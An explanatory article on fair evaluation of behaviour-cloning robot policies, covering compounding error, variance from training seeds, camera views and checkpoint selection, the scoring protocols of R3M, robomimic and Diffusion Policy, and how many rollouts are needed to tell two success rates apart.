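# How to evaluate behaviour-cloning robot policies fairly: seeds, camera viewpoints, demonstration counts and checkpoint selection

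## What does the success rate of a behaviour-cloning policy measure?

Behaviour cloning (BC) teaches a robot a task by example. A person carries out the task with the robot many times, usually by steering it remotely, while a computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the person's commands. A learning algorithm then fits a model, called the policy, to these recordings. The policy takes in images and joint positions and outputs the next movement. BC is the most common learned method for robot arms, according to *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), a large study from the Toyota Research Institute.

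Researchers judge a policy by its success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task. Two laboratories can train the same kind of policy on the same task and publish quite different rates, because the rate also depends on how many attempts they made, how many times they repeated the training, where they placed the camera, how many demonstrations they used, how often they tested during training and which saved version they reported. Readers need to know what each rate measures before they can judge whether a gap between two rates is real.

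### From demonstrations to a score

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) is a small study in which an SO-101, a robot arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars, had to put a green ball in a basket while two red balls lay nearby. One operator recorded 225 demonstrations by moving a second arm that the robot copied. Demonstrations averaged 17 seconds, or 514 frames at 30 frames a second. Each frame pairs the policy's input, which is two camera images and six joint positions, with the operator's commands for the six joints, which the policy has to reproduce.

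Training is ordinary supervised learning on those pairs. Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *R3M*, used about the simplest version there is. A pretrained image encoder turns the camera image at time $t$ into a list of numbers $z_t$, the robot's own sensors supply $p_t$, and the algorithm adjusts the policy $\pi$ to shrink the squared gap between its output and the demonstrated action $a_t$:

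$$\lVert a_t - \pi([z_t, p_t]) \rVert_2^2$$

This formula does not include task success. The training recipe consists of the architecture, the data, the number of steps, the learning rate and any other settings that determine how training goes. A single number, the training seed, determines the randomness of a run (the initial weights, the order of the data and any added noise).

During training, the program saves copies of the policy's weights, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working policy, and a simulator makes it easy to test one at regular intervals. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested their image-based policies every 20 epochs, with 50 attempts each time.

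In each attempt, or rollout, the evaluator sets the objects and the robot in a starting state, lets the policy run, and marks the result as success or failure. Cowling counted a success only if the green ball was in the basket within 30 seconds, so a ball still in the gripper when time ran out was a failure. In a simulator a program can apply such a rule, but with a physical robot a person usually decides, and people disagree. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe three of themselves watching a robot pour ice into a sink, move the cup about for a few seconds, put it down and tip it over. Two called that a failure and one a success. A clear rule helps, but it doesn't prevent mistakes in writing down the results. When Cowling checked the scoring sheet against the recordings, 27 of 1,340 rollouts didn't match, and the count of successes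 fell from 473 to 463.

The success rate is the number of successful rollouts divided by the total number of rollouts. It does not show how far the failed rollouts got. One of the pancake-flipping policies that Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested succeeded in only 4 of 23 rollouts, but it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23.

### The policies and benchmarks that recur

Plain BC uses a small network (two layers in the tests by Nair and colleagues) to map the current observation to one action. BC-RNN adds recurrence, a memory of earlier observations, which raised the success rate from 17% to 71% on one two-armed task tested by Mandlekar and colleagues. Diffusion Policy starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a short sequence of actions remains. ACT, a transformer, predicts a "chunk" of coming actions at once (100 in Cowling's study). Vision-language-action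 models such as SmolVLA and π0.5 are pretrained on images, text and recordings from many robots, and the user fine-tunes them on demonstrations of the new task.

Most published scores come from simulated benchmark suites:

- MetaWorld has a Sawyer arm that opens drawers, hammers nails and fits a ring over a peg.
- Franka Kitchen has a Franka arm that opens a microwave, turns a stove knob or slides a door.
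- Adroit has a many-fingered hand that turns a pen to a given orientation or moves a ball.
- robomimic, which grew out of the study by Mandlekar and colleagues, runs from lifting a cube to assembling a frame and hanging a wrench on it, and supplies human demonstrations.
- LIBERO, which Liu and colleagues published in 2023, has language-instructed household tasks for studying how knowledge carries over from one task to another.

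### Why a low training error need not mean success

A robot's action changes what its camera shows next, whereas a photo classifier's mistake on one picture doesn't affect the next picture. If a gripper drifts a centimetre off the demonstrated path, the camera shows an image that no demonstration contains, so the policy's next action is likely to be worse and the drift grows. This is called compounding error. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces it back to Pomerleau's work in 1988, when imitation learning began.

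Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic bound. Let a task last $T$ steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the policy departs from the expert's action in states that the expert visits. Then the total cost $J$ of the policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

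where $\pi^*$ is the expert. The square has a simple origin: the chance of a first mistake somewhere along the way is about $T\epsilon$, and after it as many as $T$ steps can go wrong.

One of Cowling's demonstrations has 514 frames. A policy that gets one action in a thousand wrong on the operator's own frames averages about half a mistake per demonstration, which looks excellent. On the robot, the same policy makes at least one mistake in about 40% of rollouts of that length. If it never recovers from the first mistake, about 112 of the 514 steps go wrong on average, and the bound allows up to 264. Ross and colleagues note that on some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of $T$. Their remedy, DAgger, has the expert label the states that the learner reaches, which plain behaviour cloning does not do.

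The bound counts exact matches with the expert, but a robot's continuous motor commands never match exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that a smooth, deterministic policy can have an execution error exponentially larger in $T$ than its training error, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. This is a worst case on specially constructed problems. In their simulations, Diffusion Policy drifted less than plain BC, and executing actions in chunks reduced the drift further. Real policies also sometimes recover from errors. In Cowling's main comparison, 23 of ACT's 150 successes came after a first grasp that missed the ball.

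A policy can also fail without drifting. In Cowling's demonstrations, the operator stays still for a median of 2.8 seconds before moving. Diffusion Policy, trained on them to predict about 1.6 seconds ahead, never started moving in 106 of 110 rollouts. After Cowling cut the idle opening from the same demonstrations, the arm failed to start in only 15 of 150. Most likely, the policy had copied the stillness correctly. Training error doesn't reveal such a failure, and error on demonstrations held out of training may not either. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), four SmolVLA policies trained on the same 200 demonstrations had held-out errors about 1% apart, but the arm started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts.

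### The layers of variation beneath one number

A policy's reported success rate depends on several things that could have come out differently, including the demonstrations it was trained on. Mandlekar and colleagues trained plain BC on 100 demonstrations from skilled operators and on 100 from unskilled ones. The success rates were 83% and 57% on moving a can between bins, and 59% and 22% on fitting a square nut over a rod. Even equally skilled operators would produce different demonstrations on another day. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one source of randomness at a time on five learning tasks outside robotics. Resampling the data caused the most variance, and changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much. Robot studies seldom resample, since new demonstrations take hours of human work.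 Cowling, for example, trained every policy at a given dataset size on the same demonstrations, so those results don't show how much the success rate would vary with a different set.

The success rate may also depend on the training seed, but the evidence is mixed. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) compares image encoders on RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark. Three training runs with one encoder scored 28.2%, 32.3% and 29.1%, while three runs with another scored between 24.4% and 24.8%. These scores are averages over twelve tasks, which probably reduces the differences between runs. On Cowling's single physical task, four SmolVLA policies trained on 50 demonstrations with different seeds succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of ten rollouts. Ten rollouts are few, but if all four policies had the same true success rate, results this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. At 12, 25 and 100 demonstrations,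 chance could explain the differences between SmolVLA seeds.

A policy's success rate can vary widely between checkpoints of the same training run. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tracks a single policy through training on several RoboCasa tasks. The policy's success rate at moving objects from the counter to the microwave peaked at 76% at epoch 35 and fell to 40% by epoch 50. Reporting the peak instead of the final checkpoint would raise the result by 36 percentage points.

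The evaluator chooses the camera viewpoint, whereas a seed is a random draw. Nair and colleagues used several camera positions in each simulated environment and averaged the results. A score from one position may not apply to others.

A success rate measures how a policy performs from a particular set of starting states, and changing those states can change the rate substantially. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies from five starting layouts, with five rollouts each. Both policies always succeeded from three of the layouts and mostly failed from a fourth. The overall rates were 72% and 80%, but an evaluator who happened to give one policy the easy layouts and the other the hard ones could have reported a large gap. After the laboratory was reorganised, the first policy went from 13 successes in 20 to none in 8 on the same layouts, presumably because something else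 in the scene had changed. The TRI LBM Team, who aimed for tasks with success rates near 50%, point out that widening the range of starting states is enough to lower an absolute rate.

Last, the same policy can behave differently from the same starting state. Diffusion Policy and its relatives draw fresh random noise each time they plan. In simulation, an evaluator can fix this noise with an evaluation seed, which also fixes starting states and other test randomness without changing the policy. *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* (2026), for example, sets the noise from the rollout's seed and the number of times the policy has replanned. On a physical robot, small differences in lighting and object placement add more variation. Cowling tested twelve checkpoints twice on the same ten placements. A checkpoint's two success counts differed by 2 out of 10 on average,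 and 40 of the 120 paired outcomes changed. With independent coin flips weighted by each checkpoint's average success rate over its two tests, 44 would have changed. Running more trials from one layout averages out this noise, but not differences in difficulty between layouts. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) separates these two sources of variation when planning how many trials to run.

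### One policy or a training recipe

With these layers in view, a score can estimate two different quantities. One is the success probability of a single trained policy. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, define it as an expectation over a distribution $D$ of starting states, and treat each rollout as the flip of a coin with that probability of success. If $q_\pi(c)$ is the chance that policy $\pi$ succeeds from starting state $c$, a quantity that *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) defines for every checkpoint, then

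$$p(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}\,[\,q_\pi(c)\,]$$

A policy that always succeeds from half the starting states and never from the rest has a success rate of $p = 0.5$, and so does a policy that succeeds half the time from every starting state. Retrying from the same state helps only the latter.

The other quantity is the expected success of a training recipe $R$:

$$P(R) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim R}\,[\,p(\pi)\,]$$

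Here training itself is a random draw. As Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) write in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, a paper on fine-tuned language models, "A checkpoint is one sample from a recipe". $R$ must also include the rule for picking the checkpoint, because that rule varies between studies. Cowling always tested the final checkpoint, while Nair and colleagues reported the best score from any test during training.

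Cowling's Diffusion Policy results at 100 demonstrations show how far one policy's success rate can be from the expected success rate of its training recipe. Two policies were trained on the same trimmed demonstrations with the same recipe, and only the training seed differed. The seed 3 policy scored 0 of 10 in each of two tests, while the seed 1 policy scored 6 of 10. The 20 failures give a 95% confidence interval (a range from a rule that covers the true value in 95% of repeated experiments) of 0 to 16% for the seed 3 policy's success rate, and more rollouts would narrow it. But a laboratory that had trained only seed 3 would have dismissed the recipe, and more rollouts would have made it more certain of that wrong conclusion, while a laboratory that had trained only seed 1 would have reported 60%. Either would have needed more training runs to estimate how the next one would perform.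 Two runs are still too few, because at 200 demonstrations seed 3 beat seed 1 by 7 of 10 to 3, then scored only 2 on a re-test.

Which quantity matters depends on the decision. Somebody installing one checkpoint in a workshop needs $p(\pi)$ for that checkpoint and can ignore other seeds. A claim that one architecture beats another is about recipes, because readers will train their own policies. Many careful studies still measure only $p(\pi)$. *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* uses 1,500 rollouts per model and visual condition in one of its benchmarks, but only one training run per experimental condition. The TRI LBM Team state that their uncertainty estimates describe individual checkpoints and leave out the randomness of training. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) makes the same distinction by reporting three training seeds separately from the interval around one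 policy's rollouts.

Even a well-measured $P(R)$ is an average, and the recipe can almost never produce a policy with that success rate. Choi and colleagues trained a language model, RoBERTa-large, 59 times to detect made-up answers. Most runs reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, but roughly one in five fell below the required threshold, and several of those did little better than guessing. The mean fell in the gap between the two groups. It is unknown whether robot recipes commonly split like this, and the usual three training runs would often miss such a split, because if one run in five fails, all three succeed 51% of the time.

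## How do the published benchmark protocols arrive at their scores?

R3M (2022), robomimic (2021) and Diffusion Policy (2023), three of the most influential behaviour-cloning protocols, all average over three training seeds. All three also test each policy in the simulator many times during training, so one training run produces a series of success rates $\hat p_1, \dots, \hat p_K$, one for each of its $K$ tests. The protocols differ in the number of tests, the number of rollouts per test, and how they turn the series into a single published score.

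### R3M: 27 training runs behind each score

Nair and colleagues wanted to compare image encoders, so they froze each pretrained encoder and trained only the policy. One training run lasted 20,000 steps. They tested the policy every 1,000 steps, which makes 20 tests, and kept the highest success rate. They repeated this for three seeds, three camera views and three demonstration counts (5, 10 and 25 in MetaWorld and Franka Kitchen, and 25, 50 and 100 in Adroit, where the tasks are harder). With $s$ for the seed, $v$ for the view and $d$ for the demonstration count, the score of one encoder on one task is

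$$\frac{1}{27}\sum_{s=1}^{3}\sum_{v=1}^{3}\sum_{d=1}^{3}\;\max_{1\le k\le 20}\hat p_{s,v,d,k}$$

A cell is one combination of task, viewpoint, demonstration count and training recipe. Each encoder has nine cells per task, with three training runs in each. Over the 12 tasks, that makes 324 training runs and 6,480 tests per encoder, and 1,620 training runs for the five encoders in the main comparison.

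Nair and colleagues do not state how many rollouts each test used, in the main text or the appendix. If each test used 50, as in robomimic, one task score took 27,000 rollouts, and if each used 10, it took 5,400. A success rate from 10 rollouts is much noisier than one from 50, so the best of 20 tests would depend more on luck.

The headline figure for the R3M encoder, 62.4%, is the mean of its success rates on three suites (53.1% on Franka Kitchen, 69.2% on MetaWorld and 65.0% on Adroit). Each of the two Adroit tasks therefore counts two and a half times as much as each of the other ten. Weighting every task equally would give 61.8%. The gap is small here, but a single average can also hide large differences in an encoder's performance from one camera to another.

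### robomimic: the best of 30 or 40 tests

Mandlekar and colleagues compared six learning algorithms on fixed sets of human demonstrations, usually 200 from a skilled operator or 300 from six people of mixed skill. They held out a tenth of each set, so policies given a 200-demonstration set trained on 180. Policies that receive exact object positions (state input) trained for 2,000 epochs and were tested every 50, while policies that receive camera images trained for 600 epochs and were tested every 20. An epoch here is a fixed 100 or 500 training steps, not the usual single pass through the data, so these epoch counts aren't directly comparable with those in other papers.

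At 50 rollouts a test, a state policy went through 40 tests and 2,000 rollouts in one training run, and an image policy through 30 tests and 1,500 rollouts. The score is the mean of the three runs' best tests:

$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{s=1}^{3}\;\max_{1\le k\le K}\hat p_{s,k}$$

Only 150 rollouts enter this score. The other 5,850 for a state policy, or 4,350 for an image policy, serve only to find each run's best test. Averaging the three runs first and then taking the best test would give the same score or a lower one, because the runs may peak at different times.

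With state input, BC-RNN scores 84.0 ± 0.0 on the nut-and-rod task Square, which means that all three runs peaked at exactly 42 successes out of 50. The score is still uncertain, because a single test of 50 rollouts has a standard error of about 5 points when the true rate is 84%.

The time limit also varies between datasets. On Square, Mandlekar and colleagues allowed 400 simulator steps for policies trained on the skilled operator's demonstrations and 500 for those trained on the mixed set. On Transport, the two-armed hammer task, the limits were 700 and 1,100. Less skilled people demonstrated more slowly, so policies that copy them need longer. Scores for the two kinds of data therefore differ in time limit as well as in demonstrations.

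Other researchers can adopt much of this protocol just by using robomimic's default settings. According to *Logging and Viewing Training Results*, the software runs 50 rollouts every 50 epochs, ends a rollout as soon as the task succeeds, and saves the checkpoints with the best success rate. It also logs the running maximum of the success rate, which is the metric Mandlekar and colleagues published. Testing every checkpoint on a physical robot was impractical, so they evaluated the final one with 30 rollouts.

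### Diffusion Policy: the maximum and the mean of the last ten

Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, published two numbers for most tasks. One is the average of the best tests, which they included for consistency with earlier papers. The other is the mean over the last ten checkpoints of each run:

$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{s=1}^{3}\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=K-9}^{K}\hat p_{s,k}$$

Diffusion Policy reports two scores for each method, the maximum over all checkpoints and the mean over the last ten. It trains state policies for 4,500 epochs and image policies for 3,000, testing a checkpoint every 50 epochs, so a run has 90 or 60 tests. Each test uses 50 starting states. With three seeds, the mean score averages 1,500 rollouts and the maximum averages 150. The choice of rule can change the score a lot. In the paper's re-run of BC-RNN on Square from images, the maximum was 82% and the mean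 was 59%.

These 1,500 rollouts provide less evidence than 1,500 independent trials would. They come from three training runs, and the ten checkpoints of a run are snapshots of one policy, 50 epochs apart. They also reuse the same starting states. In the settings the Diffusion Policy project published online for one run, a fixed seed determines the test starts, so every checkpoint is tested on the same layouts.

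Chi and colleagues disclose in a footnote that a bug in their evaluation code left 22 starting states instead of 50 on the robomimic tasks. That reduces the rollouts behind the maximum from 150 to 66 and those behind the mean from 1,500 to 660. For instance, the 95% they give for BC-RNN on Square with state input is 63 successes in 66 rollouts. One possible cause is that the program stopped after one batch. The published run settings specify 28 simulators in parallel and six rollouts from training starts, so one batch would have room for exactly 22 test starts. This is only a guess, as Chi and colleagues don't explain the bug.

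They argue that the bug doesn't change their conclusion because it affected every method equally. That holds for comparisons among the policies they tested, although a ranking on 22 layouts is less certain than one on 50. The argument doesn't apply when a reader compares a score from their table with one from another paper.

The table shows the arithmetic for one method on one task. Where two figures are separated by a slash, the first is for state input and the second is for image input.

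| | R3M | robomimic | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 5 to 100, from programs | usually 200 or 300, from people | mostly the robomimic sets |
| Training runs | 27 | 3 | 3 |
| Tests per run | 20 | 40 / 30 | 90 / 60 |
| Rollouts per test | not stated | 50 | 50 (22 on robomimic tasks) |
| Checkpoint rule | best test | best test | best test; mean of last ten |
| Tests in total | 540 | 120 / 90 | 270 / 180 |
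| Rollouts in total | unknown | 6,000 / 4,500 | 13,500 / 9,000 (5,940 / 3,960 on robomimic tasks) |
| Rollouts that enter the score | unknown | 150 | 150 for the best, 1,500 for the mean (66 and 660 on robomimic tasks) |

### What researchers did in 2025 and 2026

No single rule has become standard. Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, gave policies the camera's position as an extra input. Following Chi and colleagues, they scored policies using three training seeds, the last ten checkpoints and 50 starts, each paired with a camera position. They trained long enough that the last ten checkpoints came well after success rates had levelled off, and they gave every policy the same starts. Because computing power was limited, they trained SmolVLA only once and tested it on 500 rollouts, and its scores appear in the same table as the three-run scores of ACT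 and Diffusion Policy.

Other papers still report the maximum. *PAIR* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on making policies robust to camera changes, took the best of five checkpoints per seed. For Diffusion Policy, the checkpoints came from between 160,000 and 200,000 training steps, and each was tested in 200 rollouts. With three seeds, one score took 3,000 rollouts, but only the 600 from the selected checkpoints count towards it. Luck affects the maximum less with five candidates and 200 rollouts each than with 40 candidates and 50 rollouts each.

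*Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* also follows Cowling's rule of scoring the final checkpoint. It computes 95% intervals by resampling tasks, so they reflect variation between tasks but not between training runs.

In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six released models three times each on LIBERO, with the seeds 1, 7 and 42, and did no training of their own. These are evaluation seeds, whereas the three seeds in Lee and colleagues' paper are training seeds.

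The number 1,500 is just as ambiguous. All of these papers have scores that rest on 1,500 rollouts, but the rollouts are spread very differently:

| Source | What makes up the 1,500 rollouts | Trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, one task | 3 training runs × 10 checkpoints × 50 starts | 3 |
| Lee and colleagues, one LIBERO suite | 3 training runs × best of 5 checkpoints × 10 tasks × 50 rollouts | 3 |
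| *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models*, 50 tasks | 1 training run × final checkpoint × 50 tasks × 30 rollouts | 1 |
| Wang and colleagues, one LIBERO suite | 1 released checkpoint × 3 repeats × 10 tasks × 50 rollouts | 1 |

Only the first two rows contain information about retraining, each from three policies. The third row covers the most tasks but has only 30 rollouts per task.

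In BEHAVIOR, a simulated household-task challenge at Stanford, the organisers rather than the entrants choose the starting states. Under its *Evaluation and Rules*, reported results use ten numbered versions of each task, and the organisers keep another 20 hidden for the final evaluation. Entrants can pick the best checkpoint on the public versions, but they can't tune to the hidden ones.

### Why scores from different protocols cannot share a table

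It is tempting to copy a baseline's score from an earlier paper and print a new method's score next to it. BC-RNN shows what can go wrong, because Chi and colleagues re-ran it on the datasets that Mandlekar and colleagues had used. Both teams took the maximum and averaged three seeds, so the two sets of scores ought to be about as comparable as published scores get. These are the success rates in per cent:

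| Dataset | State, Mandlekar and colleagues | State, Chi and colleagues | Images, Mandlekar and colleagues | Images, Chi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, skilled | 84 | 95 | 82 | 82 |
| Square, mixed | 78 | 86 | 77 | 64 |
| Transport, skilled | 71 | 76 | 72 | 88 |
| Transport, mixed | 65 | 62 | 42 | 44 |
| Tool Hang, skilled | 19 | 67 | 67 | 68 |

On the two easiest tasks, lifting a cube and moving a can, both teams scored 96% or more. On the others, the re-run's scores range from 13 points lower to 48 points higher than the originals. The re-run changed the length of training, the number of tests from which the maximum is taken, and the number of starting states. Chi and colleagues don't separate the effects of these changes, and no fixed correction would convert one column into the other.

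Protocol differences can reverse a ranking. The convolutional version of Diffusion Policy scored 50% on Tool Hang with state input. That is 31 points above the 19% that Mandlekar and colleagues published for BC-RNN, but 17 points below the score Chi and colleagues got when they re-ran BC-RNN. The two BC-RNN scores differ by 48 points on the same demonstrations, so a gap between methods tested under different protocols has to be very large before it reliably shows which method is better.

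Two papers can also use the same benchmark name for different tests. Nair and colleagues' version of Franka Kitchen has five separate tasks, each with at most 25 machine-generated demonstrations and a 50-step limit, and they modified the simulator so that the kitchen moves between rollouts. Chi and colleagues trained on 566 human demonstrations in which the person performs four tasks in a row, allowed 280 steps, and counted how many objects the robot handled. BC-RNN handled at least one object in every rollout and at least four in 34% of them, but Nair and colleagues report no comparable figures. On Push-T, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, Chi and colleagues' simulated score is the share of the target that the block covers, not a success rate.

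LIBERO scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Lee and colleagues' best SmolVLA policies averaged 88.9% on its four suites, while the six models Wang and colleagues ran each averaged between 96.5% and 98.1%. Lee and colleagues' tasks were harder, because they re-recorded the demonstrations from many camera positions and tested from positions absent from the training data. Their ± values also give the spread between training seeds, while Wang and colleagues' give the spread between repeated tests of one fixed checkpoint, which is usually smaller because it leaves out the variation from retraining.

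Scores can also depend on details that results tables seldom report. Wang and colleagues list differences in prompts, the software connecting policy and simulator, and the rules for ending a rollout. Nair and colleagues warn that their scores for MoCo, a rival encoder, are not comparable with those in the paper that introduced it to robot control, partly because the two teams fed the robot's joint readings and past frames to the policy differently.

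Rerunning every method under one protocol avoids mixing protocols, but it still leaves choices open. Chi and colleagues reran BC-RNN, but for other baselines they took the best result they could find, which in some cases was the original paper's number. They also gave each method the type of motor command that suited it best, which was position commands for Diffusion Policy and velocity commands for the baselines. Both choices help the baselines, but using numbers from the original papers still mixes protocols.

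Wang and colleagues are stricter, labelling each result as faithful to the official protocol, a near-reproduction, or pending verification, and directly comparing only the faithful ones. Three of the six models have faithful results. The two highest averages, 98.10% and 97.92%, come from the other three models, so Wang and colleagues report those scores but don't rank them.

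## How many rollouts does it take to tell two policies apart?

A policy that succeeds in 5 of 10 rollouts may have a true success rate of 30% or of 70%. To see how far chance can move the result, take one trained policy, leave its weights alone and draw a new starting state at random for each rollout. Every rollout is then a flip of the same weighted coin, which lands on success with an unknown probability $p$. After $k$ successes in $n$ rollouts the observed rate is $\hat p = k/n$, and its standard error, the typical distance between $\hat p$ and $p$, is

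$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a policy with a true success rate of $p = 0.5$, the standard error of the measured success rate is 16 percentage points for 10 rollouts, 5 points for 100 and 2.2 points for 500. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts.

### Intervals for one policy

The simplest 95% interval goes 1.96 standard errors to each side of the observed rate. It fails at the extremes: ten successes in ten rollouts give an estimated standard error of zero, and so an interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this by computing the standard error from each candidate value of $p$ and keeping every candidate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from $\hat p$. With $z = 1.96$, its two ends are

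$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The table gives the intervals for policies that succeed in half, 80% or all of their rollouts.

| Rollouts | Half succeed | 80% succeed | All succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% to 76% | 49% to 94% | 72% to 100% |
| 20 | 30% to 70% | 58% to 92% | 84% to 100% |
| 50 | 37% to 63% | 67% to 89% | 93% to 100% |
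| 100 | 40% to 60% | 71% to 87% | 96% to 100% |
| 500 | 46% to 54% | 76% to 83% | 99% to 100% |

Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?*, ran a scripted expert and an ACT policy trained on its demonstrations 100 times at each of seven speeds. At normal speed both succeeded every time, but either could still fail in one rollout out of 30. At double speed the expert succeeded 84 times and ACT 53 times. The confidence intervals for those success rates, 76% to 90% and 43% to 63%, do not overlap.

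Averaged over all possible values of $p$, the Wilson interval contains the true rate about 95% of the time, but for some values it does worse. For example, a policy with a true success rate of 98.5% will fail at least once in ten rollouts about 14% of the time, and the upper end of the Wilson interval will then be at most 98.2%, below the true rate. The exact Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time for every value of $p$. Its lower end is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the value at which $k$ or fewer would. It is wider than the Wilson interval, running from 19% to 81% for 5 successes in 10 rollouts. It suits cases where the evaluator has to guarantee coverage, especially with few rollouts and a rate near 0 or 100%. For everyday comparisons, the Wilson interval is usually the better choice.

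Someone who wants a guarantee about a policy mostly cares about the lower bound on its success rate. If all $n$ rollouts succeed, the one-sided 95% lower bound is $0.05^{1/n}$, so it takes 29 successes in a row to support a claim that the success rate is at least 90%. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) worked on making such bounds as tight as possible for robots in *How Generalizable is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* Snyder and colleagues point out that this kind of analysis requires the evaluator to fix the number of rollouts beforehand and analyse them only once.

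All these intervals assume a fresh starting state for every rollout, but evaluators often repeat a few states. In a towel-folding test, Snyder and colleagues used five starting states ten times each. With $m$ starting states, $r$ rollouts from each, and $q(c)$ as the chance of success from state $c$, the variance of the observed rate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_c[q(c)]}{m} + \frac{\mathbb{E}_c[q(c)(1-q(c))]}{mr}$$

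Extra repeats shrink only the second term. If the starting state alone decides the outcome, 50 rollouts from five states give no more information than one rollout from each. The same problem arises with tasks. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark of robustness to changes in the robot's hardware setup, addresses it by bootstrapping over tasks, which means redrawing the ten tasks of a suite with replacement many times, recomputing the average each time and taking the middle 95% of the results.

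### How many rollouts a given gap requires

Comparing two policies takes more rollouts than measuring one, because both rates are uncertain. The evaluator chooses a significance level, which is the probability of declaring a difference when there is none, and a power, which is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. For true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with mean $\bar p$, each policy needs

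$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

rollouts. The usual 5% significance and 80% power make $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ and $z_\beta = 0.84$. For rates of 60% and 70%, the bracket comes to $1.322 + 0.565 = 1.887$. Its square is 3.56, and dividing by $0.1^2$ gives 356 rollouts per policy, or 712 in all.

| True success rates | Rollouts per policy |
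|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | 32 |
| 60% and 80% | 82 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,471 |
| 95% and 97% | 1,506 |
| 97% and 98% | 3,826 |

With 50 rollouts per policy, an evaluator would miss the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% about four times in five. Only an observed gap of about 19 points or more is significant at that sample size, so when the evaluator does detect the difference, it looks nearly twice as large as it is, or larger.

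In a real-robot comparison by Snyder and colleagues, two openly available models, Octo and OpenVLA, put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 rollouts each. None of the statistical tests they tried could separate the two models, or separate Octo's 68% from the 59% it scored when distracting objects were more common. Assuming the observed rates were the true ones, they found that even an idealised test given both rates in advance would have only about an even chance of detecting such gaps with 200 rollouts per policy, and would need around 500 for an 80% chance. Robot papers typically use 10 to 60 rollouts per policy.

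### Tests for independent rollouts

When each policy gets its own starting states, the data are two counts of successful rollouts. In *SHAPE*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a policy for a two-handed robot 20 times on each of six tasks. It fully completed 76 of the 120 rollouts, while the baseline $\pi_{0.5}$ completed 61.

Fisher's exact test holds the total fixed at 137 successes and computes how often a random split of the 240 rollouts into two groups of 120 would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. This probability, the p value, is about 7%, which is above the conventional 5% threshold for significance. Barnard's test lets the total vary. For each success rate the two policies could share, it computes the probability of a gap at least as extreme across all possible pairs of counts, and it reports the highest of these probabilities. It usually has more power than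 Fisher's test at these sample sizes but takes more computing.

An interval for the difference is more informative than a p value. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, use Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals. If policy $B$ has the observed rate $\hat p_B$ and the interval $[L_B, U_B]$, and policy $A$ has $\hat p_A$ and $[L_A, U_A]$, the interval for $B$'s advantage runs from

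$$(\hat p_B - \hat p_A) - \sqrt{(\hat p_B - L_B)^2 + (U_A - \hat p_A)^2}$$

to

$$(\hat p_B - \hat p_A) + \sqrt{(U_B - \hat p_B)^2 + (\hat p_A - L_A)^2}$$

For Li and colleagues' counts, the interval for the difference is almost exactly 0 to 24 points. The two policies' separate intervals, 54% to 71% and 42% to 60%, overlap much more than this borderline result would suggest, so overlapping intervals are a poor test of whether two policies differ. These figures also pool six tasks of different difficulty, and a test that compared the policies within each task would be somewhat more sensitive.

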